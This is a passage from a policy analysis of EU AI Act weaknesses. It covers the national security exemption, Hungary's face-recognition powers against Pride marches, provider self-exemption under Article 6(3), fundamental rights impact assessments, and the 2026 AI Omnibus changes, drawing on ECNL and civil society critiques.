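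Vogiatzoglou nevertheless expects the exemption to matter less than its critics fear. The word "exclusively" means a system must comply with the Act if the police also use it for ordinary crime. A company that wants to sell to both kinds of customer would have to build two versions, which may not be profitable. EU data protection law still applies when the data came from private companies or the police, and all EU countries remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. "Rights-free zone" is therefore an exaggeration, although people do lose the checks that the Act requires before and during a system's use.

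They may also never learn that they have something to challenge. The 2024 analysis is better supported on this point, because it found no clear way for the public to check whether a national security claim is justified. Vogiatzoglou likewise concludes that much will depend on the political will of those who interpret the exemption.

A Spanish case that Prabu and Wisniak describe gives some support to both sides. Since 2017 Spain has used a system called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. When the civil society organisation Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused, partly on national security grounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to grant access. The case was not about the AI Act, but it shows a government stretching "national security" to cover a welfare programme and a court rejecting the claim. Access took seven years, though,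 and Civio could request it only because it knew the system existed.

### Hungary's Pride law

In 2024, Iwańska and her co-authors named Hungary as a country where the government already used national security to restrict freedom of assembly. In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament banned gatherings that depict homosexuality or transgender identity and made it easier to fine those who attend. Parliament also allowed police to use automated face recognition for any petty offence. Six Hungarian NGOs later said the obvious aim was to scare people away from Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

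Article 5 of the AI Act bans real-time biometric identification, with an exception for certain serious crimes it lists. Attending a banned march is a petty offence and is not on that list. If Hungarian police used real-time face recognition to identify marchers, they broke the Act.

The ban applies only when a system captures and identifies faces without significant delay. If police film a march and compare the pictures with a database days later, the system is high-risk but not banned. Prabu and Wisniak write that Hungary "deployed" face recognition against protesters and enabled its real-time use, but they give no details of an actual deployment and conclude only that this "may be" a direct breach. The NGOs' statement in HVG is about the power to use the technology.

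ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union urged the European Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary, through which it can take a member state to court. They argued that Hungary had violated the AI Act and the Charter. It is unclear whether Iwańska worked on this request or whether the Commission acted on it.

As of February 2026, Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption. Prabu and Wisniak warn that a government could easily do so in a case like this. The claim would be weak, however, because a system that identifies people for petty offences is not "exclusively" for national security, and a peaceful march does not threaten to destabilise the state.

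Hungary is therefore a better example of the danger to protesters than of the loopholes described in the 2024 analysis. The government passed a law that went beyond what the Act allows, at least for real-time use, without needing an exception to Article 5 or the exemption in Article 2(3). The immediate problem was that nobody stopped it, and tighter wording in the Act would not have solved that without faster enforcement.

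Despite the law, an estimated quarter of a million people attended Budapest Pride in 2025 and police did not intervene, according to *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026). Viktor Orbán's party lost the election in April 2026. On 21 April the Court of Justice ruled against the part of Hungary's child protection law that the assembly ban relied on. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor and the organiser of Pécs Pride, according to *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). The 2026 march took place without restrictions, although the ban was still in force.

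Before that march, the six NGOs asked the new government to repeal the ban, restore the old face recognition rules and hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. On 13 October 2026, parliament removed the specific restrictions on LGBTQ+ content from the child protection law, according to Boland (2026) in *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years*.

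It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the face recognition rules. The assembly ban referred to the content restrictions, so it probably now applies to very little. The face recognition power covers every petty offence and doesn't depend on those restrictions. Unless parliament repeals it separately, police could use it at any other demonstration where they suspect a petty offence.

### The Council of Europe's convention and handbook

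The dispute over national security also reached the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Day and colleagues blame the EU, writing that the AI Act "tipped the scales" in favour of a "similarly broad and unjustified" exemption.

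Unlike the AI Act, the convention makes clear that national security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou nevertheless finds its exemption particularly hard to justify, because the Council of Europe's own European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. Under that treaty, a government can limit some rights for security reasons, but it has to defend the limits in court. This is close to the case-by-case approach Iwańska and her co-authors wanted in the AI Act.

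ECNL later took up the issue in the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, which was preparing a handbook on AI and human rights for policymakers and public authorities. ECNL represented civil society through the Conference of INGOs, the Council's body for international NGOs, and helped shape the chapter on law enforcement and public security. *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, published by ECNL, reports that the adopted handbook includes ECNL's recommendations and calls it the first policy framework to address the "national security loophole".

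This is ECNL's own assessment of its success, and it does not mention Iwańska. The handbook explains how existing human rights law applies to uses such as intelligence work and counter-terrorism, which could help a judge or an official who wants to question a new system. But it is only guidance, so it can't bring those systems back under the AI Act or make a government disclose them.

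## Self-assessment and fundamental rights impact assessments in the AI Act

"Packed with Loopholes", which Iwańska signed with three co-authors, criticizes the exceptions for police and intelligence services, which affect a limited group of public bodies. Its other three criticisms concern high-risk systems in general, including those that banks, schools and welfare offices use. The paper objects that companies can declare their own systems harmless, that fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) are weak, and that civil society has no guaranteed part in enforcement. In 2026 the AI Omnibus changed several of these rules before they began to apply.

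### How providers can exempt their own systems

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, such as evaluating who is eligible for public benefits, investigating crimes and assessing visa applicants.

Taken alone, this list would also cover trivial tools. A program that puts scanned benefit claims in date order works in the same field as one that decides who gets the money. Article 6(3), which the Commission reproduces in its online edition of the Act as *Article 6*, therefore lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

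- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed fields.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

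No authority has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its assessment, registers the system and shows the assessment to a national authority on request. Day and colleagues called this a "dangerous loophole". They expected some providers to describe a system as preparatory even though it could influence decisions about people, and doubted that national authorities would have the money and staff to check. The 2023 open letter that ECNL helped draft had already asked lawmakers to remove the clause. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights shares some of this concern. A formal opinion in its *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) urges the EU to avoid "'filter' loopholes", a reference to the Article 6(3) test.

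### A welfare tool that "only prepares" decisions

A company might sell a city a tool for handling benefit claims and say that the tool only prepares decisions for officials to make. If this qualifies the tool for an exemption, most of the Act's duties don't apply to the company or the city. Without the exemption, the city would have to tell applicants about the AI and assign competent people to oversee it. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) gives both as examples of deployer duties.

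| Duty | High-risk system | Exempted system |
|---|---|---|
| Company manages risks, checks its training data and keeps technical documentation | Yes | No |
| Company documents why the system is not high-risk | No | Yes |
| Company registers the system in the EU database | Yes, full entry | Yes, short entry |
| City assigns human oversight and informs applicants | Yes | No |
| City carries out a FRIA | Yes | No |
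| City registers its use of the system | Yes | No |

The city's duties therefore depend on a judgement the company makes. Other laws, such as the GDPR and the rules against discrimination, still apply. But Day and colleagues point out that enforcing them usually takes a lawsuit about general principles, and they say such lawsuits have not prevented violations.

The company is probably right to claim the exemption if the tool only sorts scanned documents by type. But if the tool uses an applicant's income, address and family situation to estimate the likelihood of fraud, it is profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or behaviour. The tool is then high-risk even if an official reads every file.

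A tool that checks each claim against the eligibility rules and suggests "refuse" is a harder case, because the company could argue that applying rules isn't profiling. The Commission addressed such tools in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory under the draft. Data Protection Report notes that the draft also treats a system as high-risk however closely people are involved in using it, because their involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The kind of human involvement may still help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but the company can't qualify for the exemption just because an official signs the decision.

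On paper, this largely answers the authors' worry about preparatory tasks. But the Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published only a draft, more than three months late. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The provider still makes the first decision, and if that decision is wrong, the system stays on sale until somebody notices.

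The profiling rule could also become easier to avoid. In the unsigned post *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL warns about a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which the EU institutions were still negotiating in May. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data by focusing on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person. A developer could then argue that its data isn't personal and its system therefore doesn't profile anyone. This argument would not help much with the welfare tool, because the city knows who its applicants are. It would be more useful to a company that receives only coded records.

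### What Article 27 requires

If the welfare tool is high-risk, the city must carry out a FRIA before first using it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which can include schools, hospitals and housing providers. It also covers banks that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants has no such duty, although recruitment is a high-risk field. The 2023 letter had asked for an assessment of every high-risk system.

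The assessment must describe:

1. how the deployer will use the system in its own procedures;
2. for how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, even one the provider carried out, but it must update the information when circumstances change.

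Day and colleagues claim credit for persuading the EU institutions to include FRIAs, but they found three shortcomings in the final text. The first is that deployers have no clear duty to decide whether a risk is acceptable or to prevent the harm. Suppose the city discovers that its tool often misreads the records of people with irregular incomes and wrongly marks them as ineligible. Article 27 requires the city to describe this risk and plan for complaints, but doesn't require it to fix or abandon the tool. Day and colleagues read the article correctly, though their criticism is less serious for the Act as a whole because the provider must also assess and monitor risks to fundamental rights. But the provider may know little about the people in a particular city, and the deployer's local knowledge is the main reason to ask it for an assessment.

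They had also wanted deployers to consult civil society and affected people, especially marginalised groups. The negotiators removed this requirement, leaving only a sentence in Recital 96 of the Act's preamble, which says that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The Act therefore allows a city to use a welfare tool without consulting people on benefits about it. Other organisations have since taken up the demand. Russo Botero and Scott (2025) wrote *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* for IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations. The paper calls for active participation in FRIAs and for transparency mechanisms to oversee them.

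The third shortcoming is secrecy in policing and migration. A public authority normally has to put a summary of its FRIA in the EU's public database, but under Article 49, police and migration authorities register in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Day and colleagues think high-risk AI does most damage to civic space in these two fields, and they object that the authorities won't even have to reveal that they use it. Article 49 also leaves the FRIA summary out of the restricted section, and if a provider exempts a police system, the restricted entry doesn't have to name the condition the provider relied on. Their analysis doesn't explain these two omissions.

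However, they overstate what other deployers must publish. They write that deployers "in principle" have to publish a summary, but the duty to register covers only public authorities and those acting for them. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system and notify the authority, but the Act doesn't require it to publish anything about the result.

### The guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute

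The Act leaves much of the method to a template questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must develop. Day and colleagues hoped the template would fix some of the shortcomings. ECNL has produced its own method with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution. In May 2025 the two held a workshop on FRIAs with the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, according to CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act*. In December they published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written mainly for public authorities.

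In its announcement, ECNL thanks the German NGO AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi for an "extensive contribution" to the questionnaire and names several outside advisers, but no ECNL author. The announcement doesn't show that Iwańska worked on the questionnaire, though her expertise makes her an obvious candidate.

The guide divides a FRIA into five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, part of ECNL's online course, shows how they run from planning and scoping to monitoring and review. The city might start by establishing what the welfare tool is for, whom it affects and who will carry out the assessment. It would then assess the negative impacts and mitigate them, for example by correcting how the tool processes irregular incomes. After that, it would decide whether to use the tool and report the decision publicly. Once the tool was running, the city would keep checking the results,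 perhaps by comparing refusal rates between groups.

This model is considerably stricter than Article 27 because of how it treats the decision to deploy a system. ECNL insists that a FRIA must inform that decision, "not merely justify" it later, and warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. The guide therefore brings back much of what the negotiators left out, but following it is voluntary, so a city under pressure to cut costs can complete only the official template.

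Academic methods follow a similar sequence with a different emphasis. In *HH4AI*, Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues (2025) take a system through a series of "gates": an overview of the system, a human rights checklist, the impact assessment and a final output. Several of them work for the consultancy Deloitte, and the method suits an organisation that wants to show it has complied. The checklist is only one step, so ECNL's warning doesn't apply to the method as a whole. But the method ends in a document, so it gives less weight to what happens after launch than a process that ends in monitoring.

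*Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* presents a four-phase framework built around the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. It explains that guidance on those assessments has mostly covered data protection and is less developed for other rights. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. A welfare office that copied either the GDPR form or the Act's list could therefore miss a harm to its applicants.

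### Who can complain, and who gets consulted

The last of the five criticisms is about complaints once a system is in use. People can complain to the market surveillance authority, but Day and colleagues note that it doesn't have to respond, only to take complaints into account in its investigations. NGOs can represent people only where consumer rights are involved. An NGO could therefore complain on behalf of people harmed by a credit-scoring system, but not on behalf of protesters whom police had identified with face recognition, which is the kind of case ECNL cares about most.

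Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a stronger position. According to ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, they can request documentation when they need it for their work. Under the AI Omnibus, these requests now go through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access "without undue delay". This adds a step, but the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company or city directly. They can probably also use the procedure to see a provider's reasons for exempting itself.

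Day and colleagues also wrote that the members of the Advisory Forum, where Iwańska has a seat, should represent commercial and non-commercial interests equally. Non-profits hold only about a fifth of the places, but many of the researchers on the Forum also have no commercial interest, so this doesn't prove that companies dominate.

The Forum came too late to advise on the AI Omnibus. While preparing that law, the Commission instead held "reality check" meetings and, according to ECNL, invited mainly private companies. In 2024 Iwańska and her co-authors had argued that the EU needs a general agreement on civil dialogue, so that NGOs don't depend on each institution's willingness to listen.

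### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July and came into force three days later.

The Commission proposed the changes after consultations in 2025 revealed "implementation challenges". According to the regulation, compliance was a heavier burden than expected because technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation also states that the changes do not reduce the protection of fundamental rights. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, called the law "another decisive step" towards competitiveness, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. The law is part of a much larger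 programme, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence.

ECNL calls the Omnibus "harmful deregulation" and objects that the Commission never properly justified its effect on fundamental rights. ECNL's post refers to deregulation "under the guise of simplification", almost the same words as Iwańska's signed statement against reopening the Act. The similar wording shows that she and her employer agree, but not that she wrote the post.

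According to ECNL, the Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register self-exempted systems, but the Parliament and the Council refused. ECNL credits this to civil society. The final law keeps the duty but shortens the registration entry. Under the amended Annex VIII, the provider must still state the system's purpose and the condition it relies on, such as "preparatory task", but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available.

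The regulation justifies the cut as proportionate on the grounds that these systems pose no significant risk, and notes that authorities can still request the full assessment. But that reasoning assumes the provider classified its system correctly, which is what the public would want to check. Losing the list of countries makes checking even harder, because a city that uses an exempted system doesn't register it. A journalist in Warsaw could find the welfare tool in the database but couldn't tell from the entry whether any Polish city uses it.

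ECNL reports that some industry actors, whom it doesn't name, wanted to remove fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). The law keeps them, but a deployer can now refer to its data protection assessment in the FRIA or copy relevant parts of it. ECNL supports this change and had recommended cross-references in its own guide. This saves work where the two assessments overlap, for instance in describing how the deployer will use the AI system. But a deployer might copy a section on data security and write little about discrimination. The FRIA must still cover everything on Article 27's list, so whether deployers neglect discrimination in this way will depend largely on how closely the authorities read the assessments.

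ECNL also worries about who will write the assessments. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to "support" staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any particular level. The regulation's stated reason is that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. ECNL answers that staff with less training may lack the confidence to challenge a system's output and may write worse FRIAs.

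The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the duty to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. This is a delay of 16 months, though ECNL puts it at 15. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time, since a company can't easily build a system to an unfinished standard. They are a weaker reason to postpone FRIAs, which mostly require a deployer to describe its own plans and the people they affect. But delaying the providers' obligations also affects FRIAs, because the deployer has to take account of the provider's information about risks, and the provider's duty to supply it starts on the same later date.

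ECNL expects providers to rush systems onto the market before the deadline, because the Act doesn't apply to older systems unless their design changes significantly. The regulation makes this more attractive by extending the exemption to every later copy of the same model. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to do a FRIA if the provider sold the first copy before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed the design since. ECNL's post omits the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If the city's welfare tool goes on sale in November 2027, the company and the city have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
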